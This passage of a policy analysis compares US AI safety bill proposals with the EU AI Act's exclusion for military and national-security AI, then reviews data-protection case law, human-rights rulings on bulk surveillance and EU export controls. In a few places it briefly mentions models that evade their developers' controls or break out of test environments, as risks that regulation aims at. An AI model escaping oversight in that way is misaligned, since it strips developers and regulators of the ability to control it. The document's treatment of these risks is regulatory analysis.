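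### Anthropic's draft and the fate of the state laws

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that, under the draft, officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

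The draft's thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but its procedure is very different. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding assessment.

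One argument for involving a court first is that an official who can shut down a company's research by order could use that power for political reasons. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote its draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. The FRONTIER Act also provides for judicial review, but mostly after the order takes effect, so a 45-day suspension of a model that an official merely dislikes could do serious damage before a judge ruled. But waiting for a court could give a model that is about to evade control time to do so. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act overall but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, which are central to internal use.

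Both proposals would override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The sponsors' summary mentions no whistleblower protections, and it is unclear whether California's would survive. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. After safety advocates protested, the company said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

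For AI used internally, replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act as written would be a clear gain, because the states can't inspect or stop anything. The change looks much worse if Congress weakens the bill or the Commerce Department never issues the licences that verification depends on. Anthropic's draft also carries a risk, because the department could not set standards for evaluators later and only Congress could strengthen the rules.

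Overriding state law has also been the hardest part to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The June draft would override only state laws on the development of AI models, and only for three years, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

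The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

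## How far does the EU's military and national security exclusion reach?

California and New York exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act's exclusion is much broader. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Even the Act's bans don't cover these systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus did not change this wording.

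Article 2(3) also states that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. Its last sentence excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An allied intelligence service could therefore run a system abroad and pass the results to a European service without the Act applying to either.

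### What the wording covers

The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion depend on what a system is for. Under Recital 24, a company that offers one system for both national security and policing must make it comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a facial recognition system sold for both purposes. The Act imposes a provider's duties on the company, but no duties on an intelligence service that uses the system only to gather intelligence.

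Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who substantially changes a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Without the phrase "with or without modification" in the exclusion, an intelligence service that re-engineered a commercial product might have become its provider.

"Regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to private firms that do security work for a state, such as a contractor that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. It also means that armies are not automatically exempt. Recital 24 lists humanitarian work among the purposes that bring a military system under the Act, so soldiers who used AI to decide who receives food aid might have to comply with it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers peacekeeping, which neither the article nor the recital mentions. During the negotiations, the European Center for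 Not-for-Profit Law asked in a position paper, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, whether facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission would count as a military purpose.

Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, whereas the Act's research exclusions refer to systems and models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to an army would still have the duties of a model provider. The army's government would probably object that a Commission inspection would interfere with its national security powers. The position is clearer for a model that is also on the civilian market, because its provider keeps those duties whoever else uses it. Cheverton (2025) warns in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, that rules on general-purpose AI could affect what the military can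 buy, even if its own use is exempt.

### How the wording came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between national governments, added national security to the exclusion, on the grounds that the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and seven other organisations objected that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will serve only national security. They pointed to Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for national security but police forces had reportedly also used and abused. They wanted a narrower military exclusion and no blanket exclusion for national security.

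Journalists later obtained minutes of the ambassadors' meetings at which governments agreed their position. According to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the French representative said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the military. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed the French position at a later meeting.

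Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that governments settled that same day on a text with the exclusion, which several member states wanted. They formally adopted the text on 6 December 2022, according to the database European Sources Online. The European Parliament resisted the exclusion until the final talks a year later. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues.

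The minutes are good evidence of what France demanded, but they don't show that it wrote the exclusion. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, finds almost the same wording in a text on electronic privacy that governments proposed in 2021. Many of them evidently wanted such a clause before the argument over AI began.

The final version also replaced "developed or used" with terms from product law, and added that the exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as a system serves the listed purposes. This makes it easier to apply the Act to some uses of a system while excluding others.

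### Three cases

Suppose a company builds a tool that recognises faces in live drone video and sells it only to an army. Neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act for that tool, now or later. If the company built the tool on a general-purpose model that is also on the civilian market, the model's provider has had duties since August 2025 for the model, but not for the drone tool. If the company also marketed the tool to border guards, it would lose the exclusion and, as the provider of a mixed-purpose system, would have to make the tool comply with the Act.

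The company's description of the product would matter too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that a company cannot rule out a high-risk use in its terms of service if the rest of its marketing promotes that use. The draft does not apply this test to Article 2(3), but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to call a tool military-only while showing it to police chiefs.

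Suppose the army lends the tool to a police force in March 2028 to look for a murder suspect in a city. Recital 24 brings the tool under the Act even if the loan is temporary, and makes the police responsible for its compliance. The 2025 guidelines add that a force which believes the tool already complies must verify this before using it. The tool would almost certainly be high-risk, so the police would need the risk management, data records, human oversight and CE marking that the army never had to require. Under Article 25, the police would probably become the tool's provider. If the company sold the tool to the police directly, the company would be the provider.

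The bans and the limits on live facial recognition would apply from the first day, because they have been in force since February 2025. High-risk duties begin in December 2027, but the exemption for older systems could give the police until August 2030, more than two years later. If the army had owned the tool since 2026, the police could argue that it was an older system and that only its purpose had changed. Others could respond that a tool outside the Act was never in service in the Act's sense. The text does not clearly settle this.

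In the third case, an intelligence service uses a commercial chatbot to summarise intercepted messages. Under Recital 24, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, whether or not they modify it. The intelligence service therefore has no duties under the Act at any date. The company keeps its duties for the underlying model and for the commercial product, including the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026. If the company builds a separate version solely for the intelligence service, that version is also excluded.

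The service might also use the chatbot to rank applicants for canteen jobs. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is used, this looks like recruitment, which is high-risk under the Act. The service would presumably argue that choosing its staff is part of protecting national security, and an outside inspector would find that claim difficult to test.

According to Verfassungsblog, companies that supply both security agencies and police will need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, since an intelligence service could also use the compliant version. A second version makes commercial sense mainly if the service wants functions that the Act would forbid or make expensive.

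### Where policing begins

The Act covers police use of AI, even when it concerns serious threats. Its definition of law enforcement includes "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". The 2025 guidelines apply this to any authority that uses AI for such purposes, and confirm that the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

Telling public security from national security is harder. The guidelines follow the EU's Court of Justice in defining national security as protecting the essential functions of the state against activities that could seriously destabilise it, such as terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not count. But Verfassungsblog points out that EU law defines public security similarly, as protection against serious threats to the fundamental interests of society. The court separates the two by how serious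 and specific the threat is. A national security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security also covers the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. A developer deciding how to document a product cannot apply that test the way a judge reviewing a past operation can, because the developer does not know which kind of threat a customer will face in three years.

Police and migration authorities also have exemptions within the Act. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, they register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, and providers can leave out some of the details that ordinary entries contain. A journalist could therefore look up a city's welfare algorithm but not a police force's system for assessing evidence.

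In exceptional cases, authorities can also start using a high-risk system before its conformity assessment. The market surveillance authority can allow this on grounds such as public security, according to the researcher Lydia Belkadi, quoted in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*. The permission is limited, and the assessment must follow. The exemption is reasonable in an emergency, but it lets a system affect people before the assessment is done.

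Several bans are narrower for the police as well:

- The ban on AI that infers people's emotions covers workplaces and schools, but not police interviews or border checks.
- The ban on sorting people by race, religion or political opinion from their biometric data does not cover such sorting in law enforcement. France had asked in November 2023 to keep the ability to search for violent extremists by a badge or accessory that expressed a belief.
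- The ban on predicting crime applies only if the prediction rests solely on a person's profile or personality. Software that predicts where crimes will happen is generally outside it.

The Commission's draft delays compliance until 31 December 2030 only for AI components of the EU's large shared IT systems, such as its border and visa databases, and only if the components were in place before August 2027. Other older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and new ones have no such extension. Critics sometimes overstate these delays; Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*, for example, describes a total exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities.

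Member states can add stricter rules, but Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office said at an event covered by Biometric Update that they cannot relax the Act's requirements. She conceded that national authorities might enforce them slightly differently.

### One camera, two labels

The rules for live facial recognition depend on what it is used for. Suppose cameras in a public square compare every passing face with a watch list. Article 5 lets police do this to enforce the law only for certain purposes, and only if national law allows it. None of these conditions apply to an intelligence service that does it exclusively for national security.

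| Under the AI Act | Law enforcement | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | No limit |
| Approval | A court or independent authority, before use; in urgent cases, the police must ask within 24 hours | None |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Before use | None |
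| Registration | Before use, or without undue delay in urgent cases | None |
| Notice to regulators | After each use, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities | None |
| If approval is refused | Stop at once and delete the data and results | Not applicable |

National law may still require an intelligence service to obtain a warrant, but the AI Act doesn't. The choice between classing an operation as policing or as national security matters most in terrorism cases, where either label is plausible. Preventing an attack is on the Act's list of permitted police purposes, and terrorism is also the court's main example of a national security threat. The authority running the operation has an obvious reason to choose national security, because the Act then imposes no conditions.

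Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could freely use AI surveillance on climate protests if they had national security concerns. That looks overstated given the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later. The guidelines quote the court's view that a state can't make EU law inapplicable merely by invoking national security, so police can't escape the Act that way. A disruptive protest would also rarely threaten to destabilise the state. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court can reject a national security claim only if somebody challenges it.

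Hungary is a likely test of the exclusion. In 2025 it criminalised taking part in Pride events and deployed facial recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to hold Hungary accountable for breaching Article 5. Hungary had not invoked national security, although the article warns that it easily could. That argument would be weak under the court's definition, since a Pride march does not threaten the essential functions of a state. It could still delay a case while judges considered it, and enforcement has been slow even without such a dispute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after Article 5's bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

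### Does the exclusion go too far?

The legal case for the exclusion starts with the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. A law that let the Commission inspect an intelligence service's software would have met fierce resistance and perhaps a court challenge. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* that the treaties did not oblige the EU to exclude these systems, and some scholars argue that Article 2(3) conflicts with EU case law. The more practical objection is that states have no agreed definition of national security, and if each government sets its own, it also decides how much of the Act applies to it.

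Supporters of the exclusion can answer that national law covers what the AI Act leaves out. Dutch law, for example, requires the intelligence services to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and that their algorithmic models are trustworthy. Constantino and van der Linden accept that such rules may resemble the Act's own requirements, but they doubt that every member state has equivalents, particularly those whose services already face criticism. They imagine an AI tool that searches public sources and wrongly flags someone to an intelligence officer, who then obtains a surveillance warrant based on that result. Whether any safeguard would catch the mistake depends on the country, and in the worst case the person is prosecuted for a crime they did not commit.

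Secrecy is a better reason to withhold information from the public than to exempt military and national security AI from rules. An enemy could learn from a public register what an army can detect, and Cheverton worries that even registering the commercial models behind military tools could help hostile actors. The Act keeps police entries out of public view to deal with a similar problem, and it could have done the same for military and national security systems. Security agencies might still object because the Commission can read the restricted entries, but a national register closed to the Commission would resolve much of that objection.

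Under Recital 24, public international law is the more appropriate framework for weapons. This makes sense because the law of armed conflict covers what matters on a battlefield, such as whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, neither of which a CE marking would show. Critics respond that this law is hard to enforce. Constantino and van der Linden note that any trial usually comes years after the event, and that AI makes it harder to establish who was responsible. These problems are a good reason for more rules on military AI, but not necessarily for product rules, because a market inspector would be unlikely to succeed where an international tribunal had failed. The law of armed conflict barely applies when an intelligence service watches its own country's citizens in peacetime, so the exclusion is much easier to defend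 for weapons than for domestic surveillance.

Armies also test what they buy. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not persuaded, arguing that military AI keeps changing after certification and would need constant monitoring. The standards also serve a different purpose, so testing whether a tool can find a vehicle in poor light provides little evidence of whether its developers collected images of people's faces lawfully.

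This matters when a military system moves into civilian use. Its developers may have trained it on classified data, on data collected without consent, or on data from a conflict zone unlike any European city. Gambula argues that the Act applies as soon as anyone uses the system for a civilian purpose, even briefly. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi considers that too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. He adds that tools built to detect terrorism routinely end up being used to monitor street activism.

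Ajanovic has the stronger argument. In the drone example, the police would have to document training data that the army might refuse to show them. Obeying the Act would mean giving up the tool or rebuilding much of it, and if the police didn't obey, an inspector might lack the clearance to prove it. Armies could reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to record where training data came from, even if the records stayed secret until someone proposed a civilian use. Gambula points to shared European defence standards that national authorities could adopt, but each state would decide whether to adopt them.

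### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI at the same time. A 2022 EU document, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*, listed aligning the treaty with the AI Act as one option for EU governments. This would have meant excluding national security from the treaty as well. The two did not have to match, because the Act's exclusion relies partly on the limits of the EU's powers, which do not bind the Council of Europe.

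The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI also has a broad exception for national security. Its drafters considered narrower versions. Constantino and van der Linden describe one that would have let each country choose for itself, and a later one, from December 2023, that exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. A Verfassungsblog post calls the final exception especially hard to justify because the Council's own European Convention on Human Rights contains no such exclusion.

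The AI convention states that countries' human rights obligations still apply, and its explanatory report names the European Convention on Human Rights among them. If an intelligence service wrongly flags someone, that person may therefore have a human rights claim even though neither the AI Act nor the AI convention helps them. To bring it, they would first have to find out that the service had used AI on them.

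## How did data protection law handle the same exclusion?

Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence service might also look to data protection law for help. Unlike product law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates the processing of personal data, whether or not anyone sells a product. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the company, public authority or other body that decides why and how to process the data.

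A city that builds its own fraud score for welfare claims therefore has duties under the GDPR as soon as its data team starts assembling old case files to train the model. The city must have a legal basis for using the files and may use only the data it needs. The national data protection authority can warn the city that its planned processing is likely to break the rules. An AI company that trains a model on web pages containing people's names also processes personal data, even if it never releases the model.

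The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies to most police work instead of the GDPR. Both laws exclude national security, but the GDPR does so in much vaguer terms than the AI Act. It excludes any activity "which falls outside the scope of Union law", and its preamble gives national security as an example. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of phone and internet communications, has a similar exclusion. Neither the GDPR's exclusion nor the ePrivacy Directive's mentions the private companies that hold much of the data intelligence services want, so the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had to decide whether the exclusions covered those companies.

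### Phone records in bulk

On 6 October 2020 the CJEU ruled on several disputes about traffic and location data, which show whom people contact, when and from where, but not what they say. In Privacy International, a British campaign group challenged orders that made telecoms companies pass such data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. In La Quadrature du Net, French and Belgian groups challenged laws that made companies store this data on all their customers in case the authorities needed it later.

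Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because of the treaty rule on national security. Thirteen states intervened to support the countries concerned, according to the European Court of Human Rights' later judgment on British surveillance, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

The CJEU ruled that a law requiring companies to retain data, or to forward it to intelligence agencies, falls under the ePrivacy Directive even if its purpose is national security (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). So if an agency taps a cable with its own equipment and demands nothing from a company, national law governs the operation. If the agency makes a telecoms company store, search or hand over data, EU law covers the company's part, and the state must show that the measure is necessary and proportionate.

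National security still justified more than ordinary policing did, as the Court's main rulings show.

| What a state wants companies to do | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Send everyone's traffic and location data to intelligence agencies | Not allowed |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data | Only during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited time |
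| Analyse everyone's data automatically | Only during such a threat |
| Collect data in real time | Only on people validly suspected of involvement in terrorism, with prior review except in urgent cases |
| Store data on selected groups or places | Allowed against serious crime, if the selection is objective and non-discriminatory |

A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review an order to store or analyse everyone's data.

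The ruling on automated analysis concerned a French law that let the government make companies run algorithms on their networks to look for signs of terrorism. The Court required the algorithms' criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and said that a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. In a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. So data protection law was already limiting AI in counterterrorism before the AI Act existed.

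La Quadrature du Net also supplied the definition of national security that the Commission uses in its AI Act guidelines. The Court ranked national security above fighting even serious crime, which gives governments a reason to stretch the term. In a 2022 case from Ireland, it held that particularly serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. It also held that police may not use traffic and location data in criminal cases if companies stored the data only because of a national security threat. The AI Act has no equally clear rule to stop police from benefiting when a state invokes national security.

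The 2020 rulings had less practical effect than campaigners had hoped, because a state can renew an order to store data for as long as the threat persists. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified general storage, so French companies continued to store everyone's data. The government had to reassess the threat regularly and give reasons for continuing the storage.

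There is also significant uncertainty about how to apply the boundary between agencies and companies in practice, according to the academic article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*. A contractor that supplies analytical software to an intelligence service and helps to run it is much harder to place than a telecoms company that follows an order.

### Activities, not institutions

Later rulings narrowed the GDPR's exclusion further. In 2018 an Austrian parliamentary committee was investigating possible political influence over the BVT, the country's counterterrorism office. It published the full name of a witness, an undercover police investigator who had asked for anonymity. When he complained, the data protection authority replied that it had no power to supervise parliament. The Czech government and the president of Austria's lower house argued that the inquiry was a national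 security activity because it examined a security agency.

The CJEU rejected both positions in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024). The exclusion depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so an authority whose main job is national security must still follow the GDPR in its other work. This reading would make it harder for an intelligence service to argue that ranking applicants for canteen jobs is a national security matter.

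The CJEU also pointed out that the GDPR has a less drastic way to protect secrets. Under Article 23, a state can pass a law restricting particular rights, such as a person's right to see their data, if this is necessary and proportionate to protect national security. The rest of the regulation still applies, including supervision by an independent authority. The AI Act could have worked similarly, by exempting security agencies from only some duties.

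In July 2026 the Court confirmed this approach in a dispute over athletes whose names Austria's anti-doping bodies had published online. The national agency argued that anti-doping policy was the member states' responsibility and that sport was not an economic activity. According to the CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026), neither point took the publication outside the GDPR. The exclusion covers only what state authorities do to safeguard national security, or activities in the same category. It doesn't apply just because member states are responsible for a policy.

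### Does the AI Act contradict these rulings?

In her article for Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national security exception is broader than the EU Court of Justice's case law allows. On her reading, La Quadrature du Net limits the exception to purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) of the Act extends it to private firms. She sees that wording as the governments' response to the Court's rulings. She treats the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, the treaty-level law that overrides ordinary legislation, so a future judgment could bring the Act's scope back into line with it.

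If she is right, a contractor that runs facial recognition for an intelligence service would lose its exclusion, while the service would keep it. That would matter a great deal, because few agencies build all their AI themselves. But the Court was interpreting laws with different wording, which seriously weakens her argument.

In 2006 the Court ruled that airlines' transfers of passenger data to the United States for security purposes fell outside the EU's 1995 data protection directive. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), it explained that the 1995 directive had excluded security-related processing in general terms, whoever carried it out, so the exclusion could cover private companies. The ePrivacy Directive, by contrast, required a distinction between companies and the state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", which is much closer to the 1995 wording. Even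 if the Court reads the exclusion strictly, it can't easily read those words to mean "only if the entity is a public authority".

The opening of Article 2(3) gives Vogiatzoglou's argument slightly more support. It excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act, as quoted in Laag's master's thesis, *Beyond the Scope*. This resembles the GDPR's exclusion, so the Court might interpret it just as narrowly. But the exclusion for military and security systems is a separate part of Article 2(3). Even if EU law could cover a contractor's system, the legislators chose not to regulate it in this Act.

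The treaty rule on national security limits what the EU may take away from its members, but it does not require the EU to regulate everything up to that limit. When the Court finds that an activity falls within the scope of EU law, the GDPR usually applies automatically because it defines its own reach by that scope. The AI Act does not apply automatically in this way, and legislators can leave a subject out of a product law for political reasons.

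The treaty article behind the GDPR, as the CJEU quotes it, says that the EU's legislators "shall lay down the rules" on data protection, which sounds like a duty. The AI Act relies partly on the same article for its limits on police use of biometrics. However, the EU already has a general data protection law, and the article does not oblige it to pass a second one specifically for AI.

The other reply is that legislators who choose to act must do so consistently. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the Court struck down a permanent exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices, because it contradicted the equality law that contained it. A claimant could similarly argue that a law meant to protect fundamental rights from AI cannot exclude some of the most intrusive uses. This is probably the better challenge, but still a difficult one. The insurance exemption defeated the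 law's main rule for a whole class of contracts, while Article 2(3) has a separate justification in the treaties. A court might also have to strike out the whole exclusion, which it would hesitate to do in such a sensitive area.

So the Court probably won't use the data protection cases to bring private security contractors under the AI Act. It could still use those cases to decide what "national security" and "exclusively" mean, and to stop governments from interpreting either term too broadly.

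Data protection law may matter more in practice, because the AI Act's exclusion does not remove duties under other laws. A company that holds or analyses data for national security purposes may still have to follow the GDPR. Tech Policy Press describes biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessment as largely unregulated where national security is concerned, which is fair as a description of the AI Act alone. Vogiatzoglou's suggestion that an agency's AI system must also comply if a private company originally collected the data seems too broad. The 2020 rulings clearly cover the company's storage and transfer of data, but once an agency holds the data and analyses it alone, the analysis looks like the purely governmental activity that the Court left to national law.

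### What the human rights court required

The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU member states and the United Kingdom, even in national security matters. A state may interfere with privacy to protect national security, but it must have a legal basis and show that the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights can examine that justification even when an intelligence service acts alone.

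It did so in May 2021 in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case that campaign groups and journalists brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. The judges accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. They divided the process into stages, from collecting messages, through automatic filtering, to analysts reading some of them and the agency using or sharing the results. Because the intrusion grows at each stage, they required "end-to-end safeguards":

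- An agency must assess whether the operation is necessary and proportionate at every stage.
- A body independent of the executive must authorise bulk interception at the outset.
- An independent authority must supervise the operation, and people must be able to obtain an independent review afterwards.

The British system at the time failed in three ways. A government minister, not an independent body, authorised interception. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors (the search terms that pick out messages for examination). Selectors linked to a particular person, such as an email address, did not need prior internal approval. The United Kingdom had by then replaced much of the system with a law that involves judges in approving warrants.

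These requirements apply to AI that an agency uses to filter intercepted messages, whoever built it. It is less clear how they would work for a model that scores each message for relevance without a list of selectors. An independent body could approve the model's purpose and test it for errors, but the judgment does not explain what that body would need to see.

The Convention also partly solves the problem that people may not know they are under secret surveillance. Under the Strasbourg court's case law, people can sometimes challenge a surveillance law without proving that anyone used it on them, especially if their own country offers no effective remedy. But a ruling can take years and does not guarantee reform. The court found fault with Bulgaria's secret surveillance law in 2022, and Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153* (2026) reports another ruling that the country's framework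 lacks safeguards.

### Britain's separate regime

A state can put its intelligence services under data protection law even where EU law does not, as the United Kingdom has done. Its Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. These agencies must process personal data lawfully, keep it accurate and secure, and hold it no longer than necessary. The Act also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, and gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing when an agency applies its results to them. These last two rules could apply to AI that an agency builds for itself.

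The agencies can set aside most of these duties when national security requires it, although they must still have a lawful basis for processing and keep the data secure. A senior minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover future processing. The exemption can also block the data protection regulator's powers to demand information and enter premises, so it may remove outside oversight as well as the duties themselves.

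Anyone directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash it if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. In 2001, under an earlier version of the law, the member of parliament Norman Baker challenged a certificate that let MI5 refuse to say whether it held data on him. The tribunal quashed the certificate because it covered every such request, including those where an answer would not harm national security.

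The regulator normally publishes a record of certificates, with sensitive passages removed, so people can find out that the exemption exists. But the tribunal does not decide the matter afresh, and a carefully drafted certificate will be hard to overturn. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers extend the intelligence rules to some joint work between police and intelligence services, which could move police data out of the stricter police regime.

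Even so, the British approach is better than a complete exclusion. An agency has duties by default and must claim any exemption, and a minister who signs a certificate takes responsibility for it. The EU could not simply impose this system on national intelligence services, but each member state could adopt a similar one.

### AI that uses no personal data

Data protection law does little about dangers that do not come from the use of personal data. An army could train a model on satellite images of ships, or an intelligence service could use a model to find weaknesses in foreign power stations. Either system might contribute to serious harm without processing data about an identifiable person. The GDPR would not cover such a system even without the national security exclusion.

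The same problem arises inside AI companies. A developer must have a legal basis for training on personal data, but meeting that requirement has almost no bearing on whether the finished model can break out of a test environment or help someone build a weapon. The data protection authority could punish a company for using people's medical records unlawfully, but it would have no comparable reason to stop a company that used only lawful data to train a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

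## What can dual-use law catch that product law misses?

Dual-use law covers things that have both civilian and dangerous uses, so a model that is unusually good at hacking falls much more naturally under it than under data protection law. The main form of dual-use law is export control, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. The requirement depends on what the item can do and where it is going, and it can apply without a sale. For example, a company may need a licence to email an unreleased design to its own engineers abroad.

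### How the EU controls exports

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Its Annex I lists controlled items by their technical properties, such as how precisely a machine tool can cut. An exporter whose item matches an entry must get an authorisation from its national authority before the item leaves the EU. Emailing software to someone outside the EU, or letting them download it, counts as an export. General authorisations cover many routine exports, including some transfers within a corporate group.

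The list has no general entry for powerful AI models, but it does include software specially designed to produce or control programs that defeat a computer's defences. A model trained only to write such programs might qualify, but a general-purpose model that writes them just as well probably would not, because it was not specially designed for that. The regulation also exempts software in the public domain, which would include a model whose weights anyone can download.

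Catch-all clauses cover dangerous uses of items that are not on the control list. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes three that existed before 2021. They cover items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, items for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. The exporter needs an authorisation if the authority informs it of such a use. If the exporter already knows of one, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether an authorisation is needed. So a developer that knows an army under embargo wants its unlisted model must tell the authority before sending the weights. These clauses can apply to systems that the AI Act excludes because their purpose is exclusively military.

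In 2021 the EU added a further clause, Article 5, which applies to unlisted items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (quoted in Steptoe's *Revised EU dual use regulation to enter into force*). The concern is that a buyer could use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, according to WorldECR's *BAFA* (2021), a report on advice from Germany's export control authority. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, by the law firm Akin, notes that this is one of the few areas where the EU controls items that the United States does not.

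SIPRI explains that governments had avoided listing surveillance tools with legitimate uses because they feared disrupting the trade in cybersecurity products. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) are meant to distinguish surveillance tools from such products. Facial recognition that can search stored video may fall under Article 5, while software for billing, marketing or network security generally does not. A general-purpose model that an intelligence service uses to read intercepted messages is harder to cover, since its maker did not design it for covert surveillance. Article 5 also does not protect people inside the EU. A company may need an export licence to send a facial recognition tool to a repressive government outside the EU, but it does not need one to supply the same tool to police in another member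 state.

### American controls on model weights

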